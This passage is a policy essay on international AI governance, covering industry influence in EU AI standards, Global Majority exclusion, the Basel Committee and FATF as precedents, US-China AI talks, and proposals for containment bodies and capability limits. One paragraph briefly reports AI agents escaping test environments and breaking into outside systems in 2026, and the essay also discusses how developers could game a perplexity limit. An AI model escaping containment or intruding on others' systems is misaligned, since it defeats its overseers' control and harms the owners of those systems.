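Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four.

In February 2026, however, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. But the Commission had earlier told the campaign group that most participants came from industry. A search of online profiles misses people who don't list their role, while a questionnaire depends on who answers and may count some consultants as independent. Industry's true share will remain uncertain until the standards bodies publish their experts' affiliations.

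The number of participants is a rough guide to influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of participants from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point. Lall found the same advantage in finance. The advantage isn't absolute, though, because a representative of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards.

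Time is probably the largest burden for small organisations. Working on a standard one day a week for three years takes about 140 working days, which a large company can divide among several employees. Experts usually also need to join a national standards body, which may charge a fee. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that many academics and campaigners don't know they can take part.

The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year on average, which has to cover every subject from toys to AI. Using international standards instead of European ones would bring in more countries, but *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that it could further reduce the influence of weaker European groups.

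### Countries missing from AI governance

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) examines how far AI rule-making involves countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised. The table combines some of the paper's findings with other membership figures.

| Body or agreement | Participation |
|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | 194 member states |
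| ISO and IEC's AI committee | 48 participating members |
| OECD AI principles | From the Global Majority, four OECD members and five other countries |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 16 signatories by July 2025, none from the Global Majority |
| International network of AI institutes | Ten members, of which Kenya is the only African one |

The figures for the telecommunication union and the AI committee come from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Broad membership doesn't guarantee influence over AI, because the companies that build the most capable models are concentrated in a few countries.

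Taking part in the drafting doesn't guarantee influence either. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention, but none had signed it by July 2025. They may have disliked the result or not yet decided whether to sign. Lall's account would suggest asking who prepared the text before the negotiations and how often they had to change it.

Poorer countries also have fewer people they can send to meetings and less money for travel. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that many AI specialists move abroad. They recommend funding travel to meetings and local policy research, and rotating the leadership of international forums. Rotation would give poorer countries a turn at setting the agenda, which travel grants alone might not do.

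### Rules made elsewhere

Many of these countries are also writing their own rules. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that lists environmental harm and the loss of local knowledge among the main risks, which reflects Africa's experience of mining and oil pollution. In April 2025, 49 of the union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI that proposed a $60 billion investment fund. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide in 2024 with templates companies can use to assess risks.

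Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, argue that such efforts are an alternative to choosing between American, Chinese and European models. They studied 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and 71 from the G20. They used a language model to help with the first sorting by theme, then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them.

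All four groups prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and gender equality, but proposed different methods. To reduce bias in AI systems, APEC favoured supervised trials of new policies, while the African Union wanted data that better represented Africans. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence, meaning different rules can achieve similar results.

The documents are good evidence of what governments want to discuss, but not of whether the results are similar. Establishing that would require testing whether a lending system in Kenya and one in Vietnam became less biased under different rules. The paper also overstates how far these groups represent a separate path. It says they account for 62% of the world's economy, but that is APEC's share, and APEC includes the United States, Japan and China.

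Regional rules give governments experience and a text of their own to bring to wider negotiations. This could help them, because they would no longer have to start by commenting on somebody else's draft.

### Nobody to complain to

Suppose a small bank thinks a new capital rule is unfair. Its national regulator replies that the members of a network agreed on the rule abroad. The network's secretariat points out that its standards have no legal force and that each country decides whether to apply them. Legislators say that the country can't be the only one to refuse. Each answer is partly true, but the bank has nobody to hold responsible for the rule.

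Courts can offer only limited help. A bank can sue its own regulator, but the judge will ask whether the regulator acted within its domestic powers and will rarely examine how the network reached its agreement. *Back to Basics*, by Daugirdas and Linos, quotes the lawyer Jan Klabbers, who argues that loosely organised bodies "create the impression of not being engaged in regulation at all". Officials who are merely consulting colleagues abroad may see less need to inform their parliament.

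Secrecy makes it harder to find out who argued for what. Under JTC 21's code of conduct, experts who use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission, which sends officials to the meetings, told the Ombudsman that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It also argued that draft standards and minutes are not part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

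On this view, the public gains a right to read a standard only once the Commission has cited it, when changing it is hardest. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court of Justice had not decided whether people may also see minutes and participant lists. She closed the case that November, apparently without finding maladministration, according to the case entry for the reply from the European Commission (2026).

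### What legislatures, comments and tests can correct

Defenders of networks answer that a national legislature or regulator still has to adopt the rule. This is a safeguard when the legislature or regulator can refuse part of the rule without too much disadvantage. In 2004 the EU adopted the accounting rule without the disputed option to use market prices. Companies complained that Europe was departing from the common standard, and a year later the EU accepted a slightly modified version that allowed market prices in most circumstances. The legislature's approval had some effect, but the disadvantages of departing from the common standard limited it.

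The safeguard is weaker for harmonised standards, because the European Parliament doesn't vote on them. Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission then decides whether to withdraw it. An objection may remove a bad standard, but it leaves companies without a replacement.

Public comments come earlier and are open to people without a seat on the committee. JTC 21's drafts go through a public enquiry, and the Basel Committee's charter now requires consultation. But the small banks that objected to Basel II in 2001 were also responding to a published draft. Comments work best while the drafters still have several options, so a short early paper inviting comments on which approach to take may be more useful than a long consultation on a nearly finished text.

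Outsiders can sometimes judge a rule by its results, whoever wrote it. If two programs built to an internet standard can't exchange data, engineers will soon notice. Bank models can also be tested, but a failed test did not lead the Basel Committee to change its rule on market risk. Since the 1990s the committee had let banks use models that estimate a loss they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. In early 1999 Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported that it had exceeded its estimate on five days in a single quarter. With 63 trading days and independent losses, the chance of at least five such days is

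$$P(X \geq 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{63} \binom{63}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{63-k} \approx 0.0004$$

or about one quarter in 2,300. Losses cluster in a crisis, so the real chance was higher, but that clustering is exactly what a bank needs its model to allow for. The committee nevertheless kept the method in Basel II.

AI standards that mainly prescribe procedures are even harder to judge by their results. Testing AI systems would help hold the drafters to account only if the standard specified an acceptable result and someone had to respond when a system fell short of it.

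### The return of traditional organisations

Daugirdas and Linos think scholars were too quick to expect networks to replace traditional international organisations. They examined how 19 networks described in Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) had changed by 2022, and interviewed a dozen current and former senior officials. Using a list from 2004 kept them from choosing only networks that later became more formal. However, Slaughter had picked prominent networks, and some, such as Interpol, already looked much like traditional organisations.

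Fifteen of the 19 networks had gained members. Of the 16 with public information about a secretariat, 12 had created or enlarged one. Daugirdas and Linos attribute this to the need to deal with outsiders. A traditional organisation can sign treaties, obtain observer status at other organisations and use existing laws that exempt its staff from national taxes. A network often has to arrange substitutes for these. The Global Counterterrorism Forum, for example, advertised a job open only to people who could already live and work in the Netherlands.

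Broad membership can also help a body get its rules accepted. The Financial Action Task Force removed Russia from its blacklist in 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003. In 2005, with Russia's support, the UN Security Council urged all states to apply the task force's standards.

This is good evidence that networks found parts of the traditional model useful, but much weaker evidence that traditional organisations perform better, because Daugirdas and Linos did not compare how well the two solve similar problems. A network might also hire staff simply because its workload grew.

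A more formal organisation does not necessarily answer to the people it affects either. Legal immunity protects international staff from government pressure, but it can also stop people the organisation has harmed from suing it. When UN peacekeepers were accused of bringing cholera to Haiti, immunity prevented victims from winning damages in national courts. National officials in a network without immunity may at least remain answerable to their own countries' courts.

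Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters defended informal lawmaking in *When Structures Become Shackles* (2014). They argued that treaty-making was stagnating and that a treaty often rests on thin consent, since a government can bind its people without consulting many of those affected. They thought an informal rule can have broader support if the people who write it work openly, involve those concerned and reach a real consensus. They concluded that these conditions could be more demanding than state consent.

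The Internet Engineering Task Force's open process comes close to meeting this test. Basel II would have failed it, because many of the banks and countries it affected had little say before the second draft. The defence therefore supports informal lawmaking only when a network meets certain conditions, and somebody has to check that it does. Secrecy about affiliations makes it difficult for outsiders to check JTC 21.

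### Whether formalisation has widened membership

Most of the networks that became more formal also gained members, but formalisation often wasn't the cause. The Basel Committee expanded almost four years before it adopted a charter, and the Financial Action Task Force admitted Russia, South Africa and China long before its mandate became open-ended. The drug regulators' council is a better example of formalisation leading to growth, since it grew mainly after becoming a Swiss association with published conditions for joining. Clear entry rules probably do more to widen membership than legal status does.

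A network can add participants without giving them votes. David Lewis, the Financial Action Task Force's former executive secretary, observed that more jurisdictions were represented at its meetings than in the UN General Assembly. Daugirdas and Linos count 205 jurisdictions, but not all have equal voting rights.

The Basel Committee also gave its new seats in 2009 only to governments. These new members had joined by the time the committee published its first Basel III proposals that December. Associations of small American banks and credit unions still had no seats. They sent in their objections to the large banks' models in April 2010, after the committee had drafted more than 120 pages.

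## What the pattern implies for governing advanced AI

By late 2026 advanced AI had most of the informal arrangements that earlier technologies started with, including an expert report, a network of testing institutes, companies' own safety policies and a voluntary accord between six companies and the US government. In finance, medicine and the internet, some such arrangements became binding rules or permanent bodies. AI's arrangements may not develop the same way, because the technology changes faster, a few companies lead it, and the two leading countries are rivals. Outsiders can also observe little of what matters, and the first real disaster could be too severe to learn from.

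### Decades to formalise a body

| Case | Start | Formal step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Founding, end of 1974 | Charter, January 2013 | 38 years |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Founding, July 1989 | Open-ended mandate, April 2019 | Nearly 30 years |
| ICH, on drug testing | Founding, April 1990 | Swiss association, October 2015 | 25 years |
| Internet Governance Forum | First meeting, 2006 | Permanent UN mandate, December 2025 | 19 years |
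| Recombinant DNA rules | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 16 months |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | 2 years |

The four bodies took 19 to 38 years to become formal institutions, while the two sets of rules became binding in two years or less. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly this happens for rules, since the US still had no law requiring gene synthesis companies to screen orders more than sixteen years after the industry agreed on how to do it. But a rule can become binding quickly when a funder or legislature already has power over the people it covers.

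Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away", according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. If Hassabis is even roughly right, a body that needs twenty years to get a lasting mandate will come too late. Nuclear governance developed only slightly faster. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 but gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

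The long delays are partly due to a lack of demand for formal bodies, though. The FATF's members considered giving it legal status in 2016 and decided against it, whereas the Financial Stability Board became an association within 15 months of a request from G20 leaders. So the delay depends mostly on how long it takes powerful governments to want a formal body. Informal networks can also be slow. The AI institutes took 20 months to agree on guidance for tests that a computer can mark.

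Governments will probably get binding rules for AI sooner by using powers regulators and legislatures already have than by waiting for a network to become an organisation.

### A handful of developers

Kerry and colleagues note that, at least until the end of 2024, only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to build the most capable models. Roberts and colleagues infer that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Money laundering is harder to govern in this respect, because criminals can move to whichever country has the weakest controls, so the FATF has had to work with some 200 jurisdictions.

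Because the gene synthesis industry was concentrated, five large companies could quickly agree on how to screen orders, but they couldn't make their rivals do the same.

A small group of developers can also dominate rule-writing. Roberts and colleagues expect an AI agency to be at greater risk of capture than the original IAEA, because technology companies have strong commercial reasons to influence it. Smaller companies share this concern. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so he is not a neutral observer, but the large banks' success in shaping Basel II shows the concern is reasonable.

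The group may also grow. Kerry and colleagues write that the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 built on open models, could reshape AI governance. An agreement among today's leaders would then cover less and less of the problem, unless it also limited which model weights they release for anyone to download.

### Rivals from the start

Most of the international bodies in the longer record began among allies and admitted rivals later. China joined the FATF 18 years after its founding and the Basel Committee after more than three decades. By then, both had rules and procedures that a new member had to accept. An AI body that began among allies would exclude one of the two leading AI countries from the start.

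American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It produced no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. The two countries have still taken some joint steps, and *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* lists among them an agreement to limit AI's role in controlling nuclear weapons.

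Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). Progress came mostly through trade officials, who discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September (Euronews, *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the first dialogue had taken place within the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

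At a summit in Washington that week, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a separate dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

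Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). But the next day Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

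There are good reasons to doubt this will lead to common rules on developing AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Roberts and colleagues argue that governments find it hard to trust each other over a technology they see as a source of military and economic advantage.

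Yet rivals have often agreed on how to avoid accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Brookings, which runs an unofficial dialogue on AI with Tsinghua University, describes it as "sustained by mutual interest, not mutual trust" in *From Geneva* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, also sees leading American and Chinese developers coming to agree that safety is important.

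The 2026 agreements fit this narrower precedent. They deal with incidents and military command, where a misunderstanding would hurt both countries, and don't limit what either can build. A communication channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and that it wants to continue its talks with Washington as well (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The UN's forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 together with the scientific panel. It is open to all member states and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first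 two annual meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The Global Dialogue gives countries without large AI companies a place to raise their concerns, which a bilateral channel can't do. But its co-chairs produce summaries rather than rules. Its closest precedent is the Internet Governance Forum, and it could easily have as little effect, even if it lasts as long. The United States voted against the UN panel whose reports the dialogue will discuss, so it's unlikely to let countries negotiate there.

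### What inspectors could count

IAEA inspectors track nuclear material by weight, treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and checking that such amounts don't go missing. Roberts and colleagues argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, which is one of their reasons for rejecting an AI agency modeled on the IAEA.

This claim was too strong even when it was written in 2024, because training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, most of them from a single supply chain. Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. He also said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s as the country tried to build its own supply. Governments can therefore restrict access to advanced chips for now, but doing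 so gives China a reason to make its own.

Counting chips also reveals little about what developers do with them. Laws such as SB 53 use the number of training operations as a sign of how capable a model may be, but an inspector who counted only operations would have missed some frontier models in 2026. In December of that year, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold.

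Evaluators inside a company can see more than outsiders can, but they need the company's permission unless a law requires access. Harm outside the company is easier for others to notice. OpenAI couldn't have kept the summer's breach at Hugging Face entirely private, because Hugging Face was a separate company with its own reasons to investigate. Rules about reporting incidents are therefore easier to enforce between rivals than rules about what they may train, although incident reports come only after something has gone wrong.

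### Learning from a crisis

In the earlier cases, a crisis often made governments act on work they had already done. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on telling other countries about nuclear accidents. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told the world only after Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Negotiators had the 1985 guidelines to start from, and that September states adopted a treaty that obliges them to notify one another.

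Optimists can argue that AI has already had useful crises. In 2026 AI agents escaped test environments and broke into outside systems, apparently without killing anyone. By October six companies had signed an accord, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, and hundreds of researchers had called for an international body. If AI failures remain alarming but recoverable, governments will have many chances to learn.

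So far, however, these incidents have produced only voluntary measures, and people disagree about what the incidents mean. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, regards them mainly as engineering failures. Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers "hoaxes". People may dismiss a small crisis too easily and may be unable to recover from a large one.

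Suppose each serious accident has a chance $q$ of being irreversible, and governments need $k$ accidents before they set up an effective body. If the accidents are independent, the chance that they get there in time is

$$(1-q)^k$$

With a $q$ of 10%, the chance is 90% if one accident is enough and 73% if governments need three. These numbers are invented, and experts disagree so widely about losing control of AI that nobody can supply reliable ones. If $q$ is close to zero, waiting does little harm and may avoid bad rules written before anyone understands the problem. But the FATF took thirty years and several shocks to formalise, and a field in which $q$ might be 10% can't safely copy that. It would be safer to agree on texts and legal powers in advance, as the IAEA partly did with its guidelines, so that a single recoverable accident is enough.

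### Where the AI institutes' network stands

The six dimensions that Rodriguez Toribio applied to the FATF also help show how far the AI institutes have developed. The ratings below are rough.

| Dimension | The network in late 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Members choose subjects among themselves, and their joint guidance covers automated tests | Low |
| Monitoring | Joint exercises compare testing methods, but nobody reviews whether members follow the guidance | Very low |
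| Enforcement | No penalties for members or companies | None |
| Coordination unit | Britain coordinates, and the network has no secretariat of its own | Very low |
| Decision-making | Members look for consensus, without public voting rules | Very low |
| Membership | Ten members since 2024, with no public test that would entitle another country to join | Very low |

The network is slightly less formal than the FATF was at the same age, because the FATF began evaluating its members about two years after it was founded. That record suggests monitoring would come first. Each institute might test the same model, and a small team from other members could check its work against the July guidance and publish the result. These reviews would need a few permanent staff, whom the OECD or the British institute could host.

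The United States could accept this step fairly easily. The guidance draws heavily on an American draft, so a review would mostly check whether other countries test models the American way. The United States would probably resist majority decisions, especially on whether a test result should delay a release, because nine members with few leading AI companies could then overrule the one member that has most of them. It would also have reason to resist published entry conditions, since China might meet them.

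The United States has already shown how much control it can keep without formal rules. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's institute early access to their models for safety testing. Britain was coordinating the network at the time, but its institute needed permission from the United States, another member, to do its main job.

The FATF may be a poor guide in one respect, because its members could change their own financial laws, while most AI institutes can only test and advise. Even a thorough review might therefore change little outside the institutes. If the institutes' network adopts voting or entry rules before it starts reviewing members, the comparison with the FATF was probably misleading.

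### Many forums, with or without a plan

Kerry and colleagues think governments should keep governing AI through many overlapping groups, which they compare to the internet's network of networks. If one forum stalls, work can continue in others, and duplication lets governments try several approaches and see which survive. Their best example is the Hiroshima code of conduct, which grew out of voluntary commitments to the White House. The G7 adopted it, the OECD built a reporting system for it, and by early 2025 a group of 49 governments outside the G7 supported it.

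The comparison with the internet works for information. A warning about a dangerous model needs to reach a government by only one route, so extra routes make the system more reliable. But a safety rule has to hold at every developer that could cause the harm, so adding forums that bind the same companies does nothing about a developer outside them. Kerry and colleagues accept a version of this point for military AI, where they think no broad agreement is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

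Roberts and colleagues also oppose a central agency, but they see more harm in fragmentation. Several organisations write AI standards, so a company can choose whichever suits it. Vague principles also hide disagreement. All G20 members support fairness in AI, but the EU moved to ban some facial recognition while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity. Roberts and colleagues recommend stronger links among existing organisations, including shared goals, better exchange of information and ways to settle conflicts. The OECD could supply expert advice, and the G20 could delegate particular projects to it to make the results more acceptable outside the OECD.

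They take encouragement from climate policy, which turned to many smaller efforts after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a strong treaty. They also cite the G20's use of the OECD on international tax, but that example now suggests that coordination does little to stop a strong member from leaving. In January 2025 the Trump administration declared that the OECD's global tax agreement had no force in the United States, and in June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American-owned groups from much of it.

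Stronger links would still be worthwhile, because they require few resources and would reduce contradictory demands on companies. But they would add little power over a developer that refuses to cooperate. By March 2023, sixteen months after all 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO to put the proposed tools into practice.

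### An international body for containment

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for an international body. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the body would set containment standards for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Developers would at first have to isolate such models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. Three weeks earlier, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI.

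Roberts and colleagues had set out the main objections to an "IAEA for AI" two years earlier. They argued that:

- a central agency's mandate could soon be out of date
- governments disagree about what counts as harm from AI
- the agency would need unprecedented access to private companies
- states founded the IAEA in a period when they were setting up many international organisations, and they agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human survival

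The proposal avoids some of these problems by being narrow. Whether a test machine is connected to the internet is a much clearer question than whether an AI system is fair. Governments also don't need a shared theory of AI risk to agree that a model under test shouldn't break into other companies' computers.

Access remains a problem, because only an inspector with a right of entry can check how a company isolates its models. In its account of the letter, Reuters doesn't explain what the body could do to a company or country that refused access. Some governments also see no need for the body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The registry would be the easiest part to set up, since states could join without giving anyone power over them, much as they did when they agreed to report nuclear accidents.

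### A self-regulator without a statute

Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a standards body to test the most capable models before release. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and computing power. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American firms that buy and sell securities for customers.

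OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. The reports gave no details of its enforcement powers.

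FINRA is a private organisation, but most of its power comes from the state. A 1938 law lets associations of brokers regulate their members under government supervision, and nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must now belong to one. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine a broker or ban one from working for any member firm.

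FINRA's most important sanction is its power to ban brokers from the industry. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA couldn't sue to collect its fines, so a broker who doesn't mind leaving the industry can ignore them. Another appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. The courts therefore limit even a statutory self-regulator when it acts without supervision.

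An authority for frontier AI without a statute could enforce much less:

| Power | FINRA | Authority without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for most firms | A company can refuse to join or can leave |
| Inspection | Members must hand over records or face a ban | Whatever members allow by contract |
| Fines | Backed by the threat of a ban | Only those that members agreed to pay |
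| Expulsion | Usually ends a firm's business with the public | Loss of reputation |
| Slowing the industry | Outside its role | Members only, with a risk under competition law |

Competition law could seriously obstruct a joint slowdown, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they make. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that fined its members and refused to supply shops selling copied designs. The guild said it was protecting designers from piracy, but the judges objected to a private group acting as its own government. Shared testing standards carry much less legal risk, and Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law.

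Industry bodies without FINRA's powers can still work when something else makes membership valuable. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade each plant, then share the grades with the industry's chief executives. The utilities' insurer has required membership, and a government regulator can shut a plant down. Each company also knows that an accident at one reactor could close every company's reactors.

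AI developers may come to feel the same way about a disaster, but they don't yet have an equivalent insurer or regulator. If large customers or insurers demanded membership, the authority could have real influence. Otherwise it would resemble the companies' existing commitments with a shared staff, and the main improvement would be more comparable tests.

### Licensed private bodies

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, suggested a way to keep private expertise and add some government supervision in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A private body that did its job badly could lose its licence.

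Unlike the Standards Authority, this system would let the government close down a weak body, and would give developers a reason to join even if their rivals didn't. It would also be quicker to set up than a large agency of government experts. Two of the bills before Congress in December 2026 use licensed or independent verifiers for similar reasons, but neither makes the whole system optional.

However, if developers can choose between several bodies, those bodies may compete by being lenient. Something like this happened with credit rating agencies before 2008. The US government officially recognised them, the companies selling bonds paid them, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Licensing helps only if the government notices lax certification before an accident, which requires some of the expertise that the design is meant to spare it from needing.

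Protecting certified developers from lawsuits is also questionable. Fear of lawsuits is one of the few legal pressures that already apply to AI developers, and this protection would weaken it while certifiers were still learning what to check. Certification would be safer if it counted as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could still challenge in court.

### Agreed limits on capability

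On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal resembles the conditional promises in companies' safety frameworks, except that every company would have the same threshold.

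A shared threshold needs a shared measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th piece of text that actually came next, the perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Models with lower perplexity have generally been more capable, so the agreement would bar companies from going below a set perplexity without further safeguards.

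Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay above the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

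The Basel Committee had similar trouble with banks' own risk models, and eventually limited how far those models could lower a bank's capital requirement. An agreement on AI could include a similar precaution from the start by combining perplexity with tests of dangerous abilities, so that a company would have to manipulate several measures at once.

An independent body would also have to do the measuring. OpenAI published results on its own code, which other companies don't have, and companies that use different texts can't compare their scores. The AI institutes could keep a secret set of texts and test every model on it. That would suit their expertise and give them something definite to monitor, but the Chinese developers would have to trust a network that China doesn't belong to.
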